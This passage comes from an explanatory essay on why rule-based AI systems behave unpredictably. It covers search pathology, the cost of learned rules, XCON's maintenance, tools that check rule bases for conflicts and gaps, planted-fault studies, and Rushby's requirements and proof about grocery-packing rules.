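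- If exactly one move wins, the program goes wrong by misjudging the position it leads to. The chance of error is about 1%.
- If both moves win, the program has to misjudge both positions. The chance of error is only 0.01%.

Let p be the proportion of positions that are won for the player about to move. For p to be the same at every level of the tree, it must satisfy p = 1 − p², so p is about 0.618. The three cases then occur 38%, 47% and 15% of the time, and the average error is about 1.24%, so working back one level has made the judgements worse. After ten levels, the error is about 7.5%, while a program that evaluated the positions one move away would misjudge only 1% of them.

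Real chess programs do not behave like this. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) notes that deeper minimax searches were a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. One explanation is that neighbouring positions in chess have related values, whereas those in the random model have independent values. A chess player who is far ahead will usually still be ahead after any sensible move, so the many positions in a deep search provide repeated evidence about the same advantage.

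Another explanation is that real games can end early. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, which dates from 1985, Abramson (2013) ran a game-playing program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but this pathology disappeared with the function that recognised wins at various levels.

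Nau and colleagues combined the various explanations in 2010. According to the Monte-Carlo paper, they found that pathology was most pronounced when players had many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions had weakly related values, and the evaluation function could give only a few different scores. They found it in certain parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game played with seeds and pits, but it was not widespread in real games.

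The result shows that a builder cannot tell whether deeper search will help by examining the search procedure and the evaluation function separately, although it does not show that deep search is usually harmful. That also depends on the structure of the problem, which the builder may not know for a new planning task.

### Knowledge that costs more than it saves

Adding correct knowledge can also make a system slower. Steven Minton of Carnegie Mellon University studied this with PRODIGY, a planner that learned from its own successes and failures. It turned them into control rules, which told it which choices to prefer or avoid in later searches. Each rule could save a great deal of work when it applied, but the planner had to spend time checking whether it applied. In *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1988), Minton expressed the trade-off in a formula:

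utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of checking

Suppose a rule saves 400 milliseconds when it applies, but applies at only one decision in a hundred. It saves an average of 4 milliseconds per decision. If checking it takes 5 milliseconds each time, the planner runs faster without it, even though the rule is correct. A thousand such rules would add an average of one second to each decision. PRODIGY therefore estimated the utility of its rules and discarded those that took more time to check than they saved. A rule's utility also depends on the other rules, because it saves little if another rule already prevents the same wasted search.

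Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) examined a related difficulty in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*. Their program, Soar, solved problems and stored the results as new rules, called chunks. Learning reliably reduced the number of steps Soar needed, but a few chunks took so long to match that the total running time sometimes rose severely.

A chunk that looks simple and replaces a whole search can itself require a search to match. Suppose a map is laid out as a grid, and a chunk says that a traveller can get from one junction to another if a chain of four roads connects them. Each junction has four neighbours, so the engine may have to consider 4 chains after one step, 16 after two, 64 after three and 256 after four. A chunk for eight steps could require it to consider 65,536.

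The three researchers proposed restricting the language so that each attribute of an object could have only one value. A junction could then have one northern neighbour and one eastern neighbour, but not a list of neighbours. Each condition would match in at most one way, so the work of matching would grow only in proportion to the number of conditions. However, each chunk would apply to only one sequence of directions, such as north, north, east, east, and as many as 256 specific chunks might be needed to replace the single general chunk for four steps.

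Later work showed that a large number of rules need not make a system slow. In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993), Robert Doorenbos found that standard matching methods slowed down as systems learned more rules, partly because each change to working memory affected more of them. With an improved method, two systems each learned over 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. The effect of added knowledge on speed therefore depends on both the rules and the matching method, and a builder has to measure it.

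### Abrupt change as connections accumulate

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center made the most general claim about interaction. In *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1987), they predicted that large AI systems would change suddenly from separate parts into a connected whole once the number of connections passed a critical value. They compared this to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing.

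The basic mathematics comes from random graphs. Take a large number of points, which could stand for rules, and connect pairs of them at random until each point has c connections on average. Let S be the fraction of points that belong to one giant connected group. A point lies outside the group only if none of its connections leads there. For a large graph, this gives the equation

1 − S = e^(−cS)

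S = 0 is always a solution. When S is small, the right-hand side is approximately 1 − cS + c²S²/2, so a nonzero solution must satisfy S ≈ 2(c − 1)/c². This is positive only if c is greater than 1, so the threshold is an average of one connection per point.

| Average connections per point (c) | Share of points in the giant group (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

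In a system of 1,000 rules, only 100 new connections are needed to raise the average from 0.9 to 1.1 connections per rule. Before the change, a disturbance to one rule could spread to about 10 rules on average. Afterwards, a disturbance in the largest connected group could reach about 176. A builder adding the connections one at a time would have no reason to expect this increase.

The same arithmetic applies to search. Suppose each wrong turn leads to ten further branches and a heuristic rejects 91% of them. On average 0.9 branches survive at each step, so the wasted search ends after about 10 positions. If the heuristic rejects only 89%, an average of 1.1 survive and the wasted search keeps growing. Fifty steps down, the program will have examined about 1,280 positions, more than a hundred times as many as with the slightly better heuristic.

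Huberman and Hogg derived their prediction from models of this kind, not from measurements of expert systems in use. Real rule bases are not random. R1's rules, for example, were grouped by subtask. They had an average of three possible next rules, which in a random network would put 94% of the rules in one connected group, yet R1 worked. A rule can also be connected to many others without being affected by them in a given case.

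Better evidence for sudden transitions came from search problems. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor noted in 1991 that the largest connected part of a random graph grows rapidly near a threshold, and they studied how such transitions relate to how hard problems are. Later research found that many hard search problems go from having few constraints to having too many over a narrow range, and that the hardest cases tend to lie near the boundary. The boundary becomes sharper as the problems get larger, so someone who tests only small problems may get little warning of it. These findings support Huberman and Hogg's general idea for search, but they do not establish that adding one more rule can suddenly make an ordinary expert system unpredictable.

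### How XCON grew

R1, later called XCON, has the best-known record of a large rule base over time. The first two figures in the table come from McDermott. Those for 1980 to 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned history that draws on Bachant and McDermott's 1984 paper *R1 Revisited*. The last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

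| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| End of 1980 | 850 |
| 1982 | 2,000 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The early growth surprised McDermott. In April 1979 the program could configure simple orders, and he guessed from its mistakes on harder ones that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Its rule base then tripled in five months. Handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as performing the basic task. Still, once the experts had supplied this knowledge, he found it straightforward to add, because each rule specified the situations in which it applied.

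By 1987, XCON's performance was satisfactory but the system was increasingly difficult to change, according to Soloway and colleagues. About half of its rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it to make maintenance easier.

Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, also describe XCON's maintenance as expensive. They report that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise. They had built a competing kind of configurator at AT&T, so they had some interest in contrasting the two, but their account agrees with that of Digital's own staff.

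Interaction between rules was one cause of this burden, but Digital also kept changing its products and extended XCON from one model of computer to every system it sold in significant numbers. AT&T's configurator did not store its product knowledge mainly as rules, yet it also needed frequent updates because AT&T's products sometimes changed at a similar rate.

The figures are also evidence against a runaway growth in special cases. XCON had about 750 rules for 420 components in September 1979 and about 3,300 rules for 5,500 component descriptions by November 1983, so the number of rules per component fell from 1.8 to 0.6. If each new component had needed special rules for combining it with many of the others, the ratio would have risen. XCON's record is good evidence that a large rule base is hard to change safely, but it does not show how much of the difficulty came from unexpected interactions.

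### Limiting what the groups share

Rushby describes Froscher and Jacob's proposal for making such changes safer, which divides the rules into groups. A fact is local if only one group produces and uses it. If a fact passes between groups, the developers of the group that produces it must write an assertion describing what other groups may rely on. A maintainer can then change the rules inside a group without studying the rest, provided that the group still works correctly and its assertions remain true.

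Grouping the rules could greatly reduce the work. If 110 rules fall into ten groups of 11, there are 550 pairs within the groups, compared with 5,995 in the whole rule base. The maintainer also has to consider the facts that pass between groups, but these are now listed. In the steroid example, Rules 1 and 3 might form an infection group, and Rules 2 and 4 an autoimmune group. A third group that writes the prescription would use the conclusions of both. Its developers would see that both groups can produce instructions about steroids, and would have to ask what happens if those instructions conflict.

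Froscher and Jacob also developed an algorithm that clusters closely related rules in an existing rule base. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, applied a similar approach to a system already in operation, which translated astronomers' observing proposals into the details needed for scheduling the telescope.

The method works best if the rules fall naturally into groups that share little. R1's subtasks were loosely coupled in this way, but a medical symptom may bear on dozens of diseases. The assertions also have to cover everything that matters. Two groups might each support a diagnosis with a certainty of 0.6, and both might satisfy their assertions about what that number means. If they relied on the same laboratory result, combining their conclusions would still count that result twice. When Rushby wrote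 in 1988, Froscher and Jacob had only planned experiments to test how useful their method was.

### Teams of language-model agents

Developers now face a similar problem when they combine language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of a single agent with that of four kinds of agent team across 180 configurations, using three families of models. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, office work and planning how to craft objects in Minecraft.

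The same kind of team could perform much better or worse than a single agent, depending on the task. On the financial tasks, which agents could divide into separate pieces, a team with a central coordinator performed about 81% better than a single agent. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team performed 39% to 70% worse. Once a single agent could succeed on about 45% of the tasks, adding agents also tended to help little or make performance worse.

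How the agents communicated also affected how much errors grew. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. This fits Froscher and Jacob's view that builders should control what passes between a system's parts, although a coordinator that checks other agents' work does more than a written assertion can.

Kim and colleagues could predict some of these effects with a statistical model that included measurements of how the agents coordinated. The model explained about half of the variation in performance and correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out test configurations. An agent's score when working alone would not have been enough to predict these effects, since adding teammates improved performance on one task and reduced it on another.

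## Checking a rule base for contradictions and gaps

Several research groups believed that a program could find much of this misbehaviour by checking the rules before anyone ran the system. They built tools that search a rule base for anomalies, patterns that often indicate a mistake, such as two rules that give opposite instructions in the same situation. A person still has to decide whether an error caused the anomaly.

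Compilers for conventional languages make similar checks. If a programmer declares that a variable holds a whole number and later stores a word in it, one statement must be wrong, and the compiler can report this without any information about the program's purpose. Rushby explains that such checks need redundancy, because a machine can detect a discrepancy only if the programmer has expressed the same intention twice. Rule languages had very little redundancy. Almost any set of grammatical rules was a plausible rule base, so checker builders had to look for other clues to what the rule writers had meant.

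### Patterns and tables

TEIRESIAS, the earliest of these tools, recorded which facts MYCIN's existing rules for a given conclusion usually mentioned, and compared each new rule with this pattern. For example, it might show a doctor that all the other rules mentioning two particular factors also mentioned the patient's age, and prompt the doctor to decide whether the new rule should too. This approach needs a rule base that is already nearly complete, and it can't detect a mistake that all the existing rules share.

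ONCOCIN, which advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes, had a more systematic checker. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explain in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) that the checker sorted the rules into sets. Each set determined one quantity in one context, such as the dose of a particular drug in a particular drug combination. For each set, the checker listed the facts mentioned in the rules' conditions and made a table of every combination of their values.

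One example is a set of seven rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan, checked after one rule was added and another deleted. The rules' conditions mention three facts with two relevant values each, so there are eight combinations.

| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that apply | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 80, default 76 | No problem |
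| No | Yes | No | Default 76 | No problem |
| No | No | Yes | 82, default 76 | No problem |
| No | No | No | Default 76 | No problem |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 67, 667 | Redundancy |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 69, 600 | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 does not conflict with Rules 80 and 82 because it is a default, which the engine uses only if no other rule applies. All the problems concern patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose. Two groups of these patients have no rule. For another group, Rule 600 sets the dose to the lower of the previous dose and a fixed limit, while Rule 69 also includes a reduction for the blood counts. Someone reading the seven rules in a list could easily have missed this.

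The team ran the checker repeatedly while building ONCOCIN. It suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and it found conflicts and redundancies, usually because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong context. It once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of facts, and when the team discussed it, they realised that several yes-or-no facts should have been different values of a single fact. The specialists also found the tables much easier to read than the individual rules. But Suwa and colleagues do not say how many errors the checker found, or how many of them ordinary testing would have revealed.

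### Six kinds of anomaly

Nguyen and colleagues at the aerospace company Lockheed extended these checks in a program called CHECK. According to *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987), it could handle both goal-driven and data-driven rules, and it also detected chains of rules that form a loop. The main anomalies that CHECK and similar tools looked for are these:

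| Anomaly | Definition | One rule | Another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Two rules apply in the same situation and have the same result. | If the patient has a fever and a rash, then order a blood test. | If the patient has a rash and a fever, then order a blood test. |
| Conflict | Two rules apply in the same situation and have incompatible results. | If the patient has an infection, then give steroids. | If the patient has an infection, then withhold steroids. |
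| Subsumption | Two rules have the same result, but one has extra conditions. | If the patient has a fever, then order a blood test. | If the patient has a fever and a cough, then order a blood test. |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its starting point. | If the patient is dehydrated, then the patient lacks fluid. | If the patient lacks fluid, then the patient is dehydrated. |
| Missing rule | No rule applies in a situation that requires a result. | If the white cell count is low, then give half the dose. | If the white cell count is normal, then give the full dose. |
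| Unreachable conclusion | A rule's conclusion is neither a final answer nor a condition of another rule. | If the patient has a rash, then the skin is affected. | If the skin is involved, then call a dermatologist. |

The white-cell rules do not cover a patient with a high count. In the last example, the author presumably intended "affected" and "involved" to mean the same thing, but the engine compares only the words themselves, so the dermatologist is never called.

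Suwa and colleagues considered conflict certain to be an error, but not redundancy or subsumption. Two copies of a rule do no harm if the engine stops after one succeeds, though they may cause trouble later if someone corrects only one of them. In a system with certainty factors, the two copies would count the same evidence twice. Subsumption can be deliberate, because an author may want the more specific rule to add a little weight to the conclusion. Reports of missing rules often concern cases that cannot occur. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, gives the examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants.

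### A contradiction spread over five rules

CHECK and the ONCOCIN checker looked for conflicts between pairs of rules, so they could miss a clash like the earlier one over steroids, which involved four. Rushby's abstract original of that example has five rules:

1. If P or Q, then A.
2. If Q or R, then B.
3. If A and B, then T.
4. If A, then D.
5. If B, then not D.

Suppose the user enters Q. Rule 1 gives A and Rule 2 gives B. Rule 3 then gives T, Rule 4 gives D, and Rule 5 gives not D. None of the ten pairs of rules fits the definition of a conflict. Rules 4 and 5 have opposite conclusions, but their conditions are different. Rule 3 suggests that the author expected A and B to occur together, but a check of pairs doesn't use this information.

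Bellman and Walter proposed a better test, which Rushby restates in simpler terms. The checker begins by collecting all the conditions that can lead to each conclusion and tracing them back to the system's inputs. Here, D follows from "P or Q", and not D follows from "Q or R". The checker then tests whether both can hold together:

(P or Q) and (Q or R) = Q or (P and R)

The contradiction arises in five of the eight combinations of P, Q and R. Q is enough to produce it, and so are P and R together, though a reader might well overlook the second case. The builder could dismiss that case if P and R never occur together in practice. But if Q can occur at all, at least one rule has to change.

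A similar test finds gaps. The checker collects the conditions for every possible value of a quantity and tests whether together they cover all cases. In one of Bellman and Walter's examples, when another condition is not met, a quantity is "high" if a reading is above 20, "medium" if it is above 6 but not above 20, and "false" if it is below 6. No rule covers a reading of exactly 6. Bellman and Walter needed several pages of algebra to discover this. Rushby entered the conditions into a theorem prover, which failed to prove that they covered every case. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", it completed the proof in a couple of seconds.

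### The cost of following every chain

Allen Ginsberg of AT&T Bell Laboratories automated the tracing in a program called KB-Reducer, which Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, describes in detail. It starts with rules that depend only on inputs, then takes those that depend on their conclusions, and so on. For each conclusion, it records the smallest sets of inputs that are sufficient to produce it. For Rushby's five rules, these are:

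| Conclusion | Smallest sufficient sets of inputs |
|---|---|
| A | P alone; Q alone |
| B | Q alone; R alone |
| T | Q alone; P and R together |
| D | P alone; Q alone |
| Not D | Q alone; R alone |

KB-Reducer would report a contradiction because Q alone appears in the last two rows. It would also report a potential contradiction for P and R, unless the user had declared that they cannot occur together.

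Tracing every chain of rules takes much more work than comparing rules in pairs. A rule base of 570 rules has 162,165 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. But if three rules can establish each condition, there are nine ways to complete a chain of two steps and 59,049 ways to complete a chain of ten. In the worst case, KB-Reducer has to consider every combination of inputs, where each input can be true, false or absent. With 25 inputs, there are 3²⁵ combinations, or about 850 billion.

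Ginsberg argued that this would rarely happen, because somebody would first have to write rules that distinguished among all those combinations. Experience supported him. KB-Reducer generated about 35,000 sets of inputs for a real system of 570 rules, which took 10 hours of computing time. Boeing analysed seven of its systems with a later version and found a variety of faults. None of the seven came close to the worst case, although the tool was still very expensive to run. (Its original test for redundancy was itself faulty, because the result depended on the order in which the program processed the rules.)

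COVER, a checker from Concordia University in Montreal, was designed to look first for the problems that take the least computation to find. It begins with dead ends, such as a condition that nothing can satisfy, which it finds in time proportional to the number of rules. It then compares pairs of rules, and finally traces whole chains. This order also makes the reports easier to understand. A single duplicate rule creates an anomaly in every chain that uses it, so a builder who removes it early avoids a long list of warnings with the same cause.

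COVER limits its search for missing rules to combinations of facts that existing rules or chains already connect. This avoids many meaningless suggestions. But if the experts never realised that two facts were related, COVER will probably not suggest a rule that combines them.

### Consistent as logic, contradictory as rules

A set of statements is consistent in logic if all of them can be true at once. The two conflicting rules about steroids in the table of anomalies are consistent in this sense. Read as statements, they mean that every patient with an infection gets steroids and that no such patient gets them, and both are true if nobody has an infection. But if the doctor enters an infection, the inference engine accepts it as a fact and may issue both instructions.

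Rules can also appear to conflict when they don't in practice. If the two anaemia rules are read as statements that always hold, they recommend both iron and further investigation for a patient with an enlarged spleen, but the engine only ever fires one of them. Ginsberg therefore insisted that a checker must take account of how the engine works. KB-Reducer, for example, assumes an engine that fires every rule whose conditions hold, without conflict resolution.

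Rushby complained that the designers of these tools had not defined "consistency" and "completeness" rigorously, so it was hard to say what their checks established. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), disagreed that the theory was poorly understood and gave formal definitions. They define a rule base as contradictory if some permissible set of inputs leads to conclusions that the experts have declared incompatible, such as a patient being both male and pregnant. This definition correctly covers the conflict over steroids, because an infection is a permissible input.

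Their answer is convincing for rules that only state facts. It does not cover rules with certainty factors, and it deliberately leaves the engine's policy to be verified separately. *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* still says that the field lacks a suitable theory of what rule languages mean, and that this makes the tools hard to assess.

### Anomalies in working systems

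Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five systems that their developers had already tested and delivered. *Building the Right System Right* (1998) gives figures for four of them. In the table, "redundancy" includes subsumed rules, rules that can never fire and unusable conclusions.

| System | Purpose | Size (rules and similar items) | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
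| MMU FDIR | Diagnosing faults in an astronaut's backpack | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| TAPES | Recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| DISPLAN | Planning health care | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | Diagnosing faults for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

DISPLAN had 66 of the 118 anomalies, while DMS1, which was more than twice as large, had only 17. Preece and Shinghal point out that DISPLAN was the only one of their five systems to make extensive use of variables, which let one rule cover many cases. One of its rules concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another marked every category of home assessment as irrelevant for such patients. "Going home" was one of those categories, so the system gave it two incompatible values, "no" and "irrelevant".

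Preece and Shinghal report that the anomalies frequently corresponded to errors. In MMU FDIR, one rule was meant to report that automatic stabilisation had failed to correct a roll. It required the stabilisation to be off while its gyroscope was on, which was impossible, so the rule could never fire. It should have required the stabilisation to be on. In DISPLAN, COVER found a redundant rule left over after someone introduced a new concept without fully updating the rule base, which shows that a checker can help with maintenance.

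Loops, overlapping rules and apparently missing rules were often harmless. Some loops were intentional. Some general rules overlapped with specific ones, but the engine always chose the specific one. Some apparently missing rules concerned situations in which the system should do nothing. COVER raised a similar false alarm when it checked DMS1. It suggested a rule for the case in which replacing a fuse that had not blown had solved the problem, but nobody would replace such a fuse. The table shows no gaps for DMS1, so the table's figures may already exclude some false alarms of this kind.

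Preece and Shinghal concluded that the simplest checks, for dead ends and unused inputs, were the most useful. They required few resources, and what they found was very likely to be an error.

### Finding faults planted on purpose

Counts of the errors found in real systems do not show how many a checker missed, because nobody knows the total. Some researchers therefore planted faults in a rule base and measured how many each method found. Preece reviews three such studies in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*.

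In a University of Minnesota study of a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing, a checker that compared only pairs of rules found 38% of the faults that came from the specification, 27% of those from the design and 19% of those from the implementation. Tests of the system's required functions found 75%, 92% and 62%. But the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible in industry, and the checker was very basic.

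The company SAIC compared an enhanced version of the checker COVER with manual inspection on two systems for the nuclear power industry. Groups that used the enhanced version found 59% of the faults. Groups with this tool or a simulated improvement on it found almost twice as many faults as groups without a tool, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. This is good evidence that a checker helps people who would otherwise only read the rules. A survey that Preece cites found that reading was the most common method among developers of business systems.

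Researchers at the University of Savoie planted faults in three versions of a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace equipment. They used one tool to look for redundancy and conflict, another to look for gaps, and a third to generate test cases. Together the tools found at least 61% of the faults in every version. Fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, so each tool mostly found faults that the others missed. Preece considered this the best evidence for combining methods, but warned that three versions of one system were too few for statistical confidence. The percentages also depend on which faults the researchers chose to plant.

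### Two readings of the same counts

Supporters of checking argued that their tools were effective because they found so many problems. Rushby suspected that the tools found so many because rule bases were so unreliable. If such crude tools could detect problems, he asked, "how many deeper problems must remain undetected?" He cited Pearce's comparison of two satellite-diagnosis systems, in which the system with seven reported anomalies also failed more test cases than the one with none.

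Both readings are plausible. COVER found errors in systems that had already passed their developers' tests, so checking was worth the effort. But up to 39% of the planted faults in the Savoie study were missed by all three tools, which supports Rushby's warning.

Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, examined the 104 rules of MMU FDIR, a prototype commissioned by NASA. With simple tools and careful reading, they found two rules with the same name, four facts that no rule ever used, and a rule that concluded "checking thruster" when it should have concluded "checking thrusters". They also found the mistaken stabilisation condition in four rules.

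The most serious fault was that the system depended on the order of its rules. They discovered this only when they tried to work out by hand why the system behaved as it did, and then ran experiments on it. In one experiment they gave it a faulty control unit and moved the recovery rules ahead of the rules for testing the unit. The system marked the unit as suspect but declared it good without testing it. The original order worked only because that version of the engine happened to give priority to earlier rules, which its manual warned users not to rely on. None of the anomaly definitions mentions rule order, so a checker could have approved both the original rule base and the rearranged one.

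This program was a prototype that its developers had not tested exhaustively, and Rushby and Crow considered its task unsuitable for rules. It also appears repeatedly in the literature, so the published evidence covers fewer independent systems than there are studies. For example, *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes how Lockheed tested its later checking tools on the same program.

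Comparing rules with one another does not reveal every error. Suppose someone swaps the doses in the two white-cell rules, so that patients with a low count get the full dose and those with a normal count get half. The rules still cover the same situations and do not conflict. A checker would give the same report for both versions, because it does not compare the rules with medical knowledge. It would also miss the two newspaper rules that count one witness twice, since they mention different papers and look like separate evidence.

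To catch the swapped doses, a checker would need an independent statement of what the system should do. Such statements were often missing. In *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, French, Culbert and Hamilton describe a survey of projects at NASA, other government agencies and private companies. Fewer than half of the projects had documented requirements, and the systems in use were generally less accurate or reliable than their developers and users had expected. NASA and IBM responded with a four-day workshop on checking and testing methods. Several weeks later, the organisers contacted a small sample of participants, whose most common answer was that they had not yet had a chance to use the methods.

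## Stating requirements and proving that they hold

A specification is an independent statement of what a program must do, such as the one a checker would need to catch the swapped doses. Some researchers thought missing specifications were much of the reason that systems with readable rules behaved unpredictably. If builders stated what a system had to do, they could try to prove that it would do so in every case, including untested ones. Others replied that for many AI problems, nobody could write a specification before a working program existed.

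### Why expert systems lacked requirements

Engineers distinguish verification, which compares a program with its specification, from validation, which checks whether the program meets its users' needs. Conventional verification traces each requirement through a series of documents, from the customer's first statement to the detailed design and the code. Green and Keyes, whom Rushby quotes at length, explain why this rarely worked for expert systems.

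Customers often ordered a system without fully understanding what they needed. Some left requirements out of the contract because they thought them too restrictive or not worth the cost. The builders then showed the system to the customer and refined it, so the requirements changed quickly and often went unrecorded. The documents that should have linked the requirements to the code were vague, out of date or missing. This made testing harder, because a tester who doesn't know what a system should do has to guess which tests to run and may not recognise a failure.

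Green and Keyes called the result a vicious circle. Customers did not ask for verification because nobody knew how to do it, nobody knew how because nobody had tried, and nobody tried because no customer asked.

Rushby thought that much of this came from the culture of AI rather than the nature of its problems. He agreed that building a prototype is sometimes the only way to discover what a system should do. But he objected to selling the prototype, and wanted builders to use what they learned from it to write proper requirements.

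### The case for running the program first

In *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, Partridge and Wilks argued that AI should stop trying to imitate conventional software engineering. They called the strictest conventional method SPIV ("Specify-Prove-Implement-Verify"). Practical engineers usually skipped the proof, but they still assumed that a complete specification came first and that every output was clearly right or wrong. Partridge and Wilks thought both assumptions failed for much of AI, and they defended its traditional method, which they called RUDE ("Run-Understand-Debug-Edit").

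Their main example was a program that understands ordinary language. A complete specification would have to determine which sentences are meaningful, but people constantly produce and understand sentences that any such specification would exclude. A specification of English written in 1986 would probably have ruled out "she texted me a selfie". Many sentences also have several more or less adequate interpretations, depending on the context, so demanding the correct one makes little sense. Partridge and Wilks therefore wanted to judge programs by their adequacy. The builder would run the program, work out why it behaved as it did, change it and repeat until it was good enough.

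They doubted that one prototype would teach builders enough to write a full specification, though advocates of prototyping hoped it would. But they admitted that RUDE was not yet a disciplined method. Builders needed ways to keep a program well organised as it grew, and to derive an abstract description of it from its observed behaviour. Without these, RUDE was close to the trial and error that Parnas blamed for programs that nobody understood.

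The argument is strong for language, which Partridge and Wilks considered the clearest case, but weaker for tasks with some exact constraints, such as loading an aircraft. Their notion of adequacy also seems to need a partial specification. They suggested that a program might count as adequate if it had no major inadequacies, but a builder can apply this test only after deciding which failures are major.

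### Three kinds of requirement

Rushby compromised by separating the requirements that builders could state exactly from those they could not. Service requirements cover ordinary matters such as the form of the input and output, the program's speed and its ability to explain its answers. Competency requirements cover the knowledge or skill the system needs. Rushby divided these into desired competency, which is how well the system should perform, and minimum competency, which is the worst performance that is acceptable.

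| Kind of requirement | Example for the aircraft-loading planner AALPS | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Accept a list of equipment and print a loading plan. | Conventional tests |
| Desired competency | Load about as much as an experienced quartermaster would. | Comparison with human experts |
| Minimum competency | Keep the aircraft balanced at every stage of unloading. | Calculation or proof |

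The balance requirement is exact, but it is easy to violate by accident. Suppose an empty aircraft weighs 40 tonnes and must keep its centre of gravity within 1 metre of a certain point. A plan places a 10-tonne vehicle 6 metres in front of this point and two 5-tonne vehicles 6 metres behind it. The aircraft takes off in perfect balance. If the crew drops both rear vehicles by parachute first, the centre of gravity moves forward by

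(10 × 6) / (40 + 10) = 1.2 metres

and the aircraft is outside its limit. If the crew instead drops one rear vehicle, then the front one, then the other rear one, the centre of gravity is never more than 0.67 metres from the point after any drop. A complete check would also include its movement while each vehicle rolls towards the door.

Rushby suggested that a mathematical proof might go further than checking each plan and show that AALPS could never produce an unbalanced one. For a planner on the ground, checking is probably enough, because the operator can ask for another plan. A proof would be more valuable for a cockpit system that had to respond at once, because rejecting its only answer might leave the pilot without one.

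### A proof about grocery bags

To show what such a proof might look like, Rushby used three rules from a toy expert system for packing groceries, which he took from a textbook by Patrick Winston:

- **Large items.** If the current step is to pack large items, a large item remains, and there is a bag that is empty or holds large items and is not yet full, then put the item in that bag.
- **Medium items.** If the current step is to pack medium items, a medium item remains, and there is a bag that is empty or holds medium items and is not yet full, then put the item in that bag.
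- **Small items.** If the current step is to pack small items, a small item remains, and there is a bag that is not yet full, then put the item in that bag.

Winston had not defined "full", so Rushby defined a bag as full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium items, 24 small items or an equivalent mixture. He also assumed that large items weigh at most 4 lb, that medium and small items weigh at most 2 lb, and that a bag may break at 30 lb. The requirement is that every bag always weighs less than 30 lb.

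The shop sells six products, so there are 6ʳ possible orders of r items. For orders of up to 100 items, the number of tests is

6⁰ + 6¹ + 6² + … + 6¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.8 × 10⁷⁷

This counts the same groceries in a different sequence as a separate test, which is reasonable because the sequence of facts can affect what an inference engine does. If the sequence didn't matter, there would be only about 1.7 billion combinations of groceries, and a computer could test them all.

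Rushby's proof uses induction. The first step is to show that the requirement holds at the start. The second is to show that if every bag weighs less than 30 lb before any rule fires, every bag will still weigh less than 30 lb afterwards. If both steps succeed, the requirement holds however many rules fire.

The first step is easy, because all the bags start empty. The second requires checking each rule at its most dangerous:

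| Rule | Heaviest safe bag to which the rule can add an item | Weight after adding the heaviest item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large items | 5 large items, 20 lb | 24 lb | Safe |
| Medium items | 11 medium items, 22 lb | 24 lb | Safe |
| Small items | 14 small items, 28 lb | 30 lb | The bag may break |

The proof therefore fails for the small-items rule. The definition of "full" limits the space items take up, but small items can be heavy for their size. The rule would keep adding them until the bag held 24, which could weigh 48 lb. A tester who happened to order 15 of the heaviest small items would also have found this fault, but the proof reveals it without anyone having to think of that order.

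Rushby suggested either stronger bags or an additional condition on the rule. The condition cannot use the actual weights, because the system knows only the size of each item. But it can use the maximum weights:

- **Repaired small-items rule.** If the current step is to pack small items, a small item remains, and there is a bag that is not yet full and whose estimated weight is at most 26 lb, then put the item in that bag. To estimate the weight, count 4 lb for each large item and 2 lb for every other item.

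A bag never weighs more than its estimate. Before this rule fires, the bag weighs at most 26 lb, and afterwards it weighs at most 28 lb. The other two rules have not changed, so their parts of the proof still hold, and no bag can break.

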